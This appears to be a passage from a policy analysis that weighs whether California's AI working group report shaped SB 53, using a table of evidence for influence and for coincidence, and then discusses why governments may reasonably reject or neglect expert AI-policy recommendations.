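Even when a law matches a recommendation, legislators may have planned it anyway. The National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) matches each recommendation to a section of the act, which makes the resemblance easy to check but doesn't show who had the idea first. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the executive director writes that members of Congress and their staff worked closely with the commission, so its recommendations could reflect what legislators already wanted.

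California's working group is a good test, because the bill existed before its final report of 17 June 2025.

| Evidence to look for | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the bill after the report | In February SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill. By 8 July it also required safety protocols and incident reports | Influence |
| The same ideas without the report | SB 1047 contained many of them in 2024, and New York's legislature passed a similar bill five days before the report | Coincidence |
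| Documents that trace a specific clause to the report | The July analysis says the audit requirement implements the group's advice | Influence |
| Participants' own accounts | Senator Wiener testified that he had incorporated parts of the report | Influence, but he had a motive to say so |
| Matching omissions | The group barely discussed legal liability, and SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm | Either, since the veto could explain both |

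The account of the February bill comes from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The date of the New York vote comes from Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), and Wiener's testimony comes from a CalMatters transcript.

Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had appointed the group, so he had a tactical reason to credit its report whether or not it had changed his plans. The governor also had an incentive to credit the report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a release from the California Governor's Office, calls the law "responsive to" it. The group's leaders made a weaker claim in the same release, writing that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

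Drafts or letters from before June that show what Wiener already intended to add would help settle the question. So would a clause that the group proposed and that appeared in neither SB 1047 nor the New York bill. Without such evidence, political cover for the governor remains the most likely explanation. Legislators removed the outside audit, the clause with the clearest link to the report.

After the June vote, New York legislators agreed to align their law more closely with California's SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Some safety advocates complained that the changes weakened it considerably. The California report may therefore have indirectly weakened New York's law.

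### Good reasons to say no

A government can be right to turn down expert advice. Experts can estimate what a rule would prevent, but voters can't remove them if the rule proves too burdensome. It is a political choice how much delay or expense to accept for a given reduction in risk. Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a sensible complaint about a law companies must follow. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that removed regulations but kept evaluations and biosecurity measures, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). An elected government is entitled to make such choices, even if some turn out badly.

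Later events can also make a recommendation outdated, as happened with Gladstone's suggested compute ceiling, GAO's request to the now-absorbed USAID, and the science committee's advice to focus on present harms.

Rejected recommendations are sometimes revived later. Tama recalls that President George W. Bush rejected the Iraq Study Group's main proposals in 2006 and that Barack Obama later adopted them as president. In AI policy, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have again proposed the outside audits that California dropped.

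This defence works for governments that refuse openly and give reasons. It is much weaker for those that agree and then do nothing, which is far more common. Of the 42 recommendations, governments rejected four and accepted 15 without acting on them. Ministers have to give reasons for refusing, which others can challenge, but they can agree and then let the matter drop without explanation.
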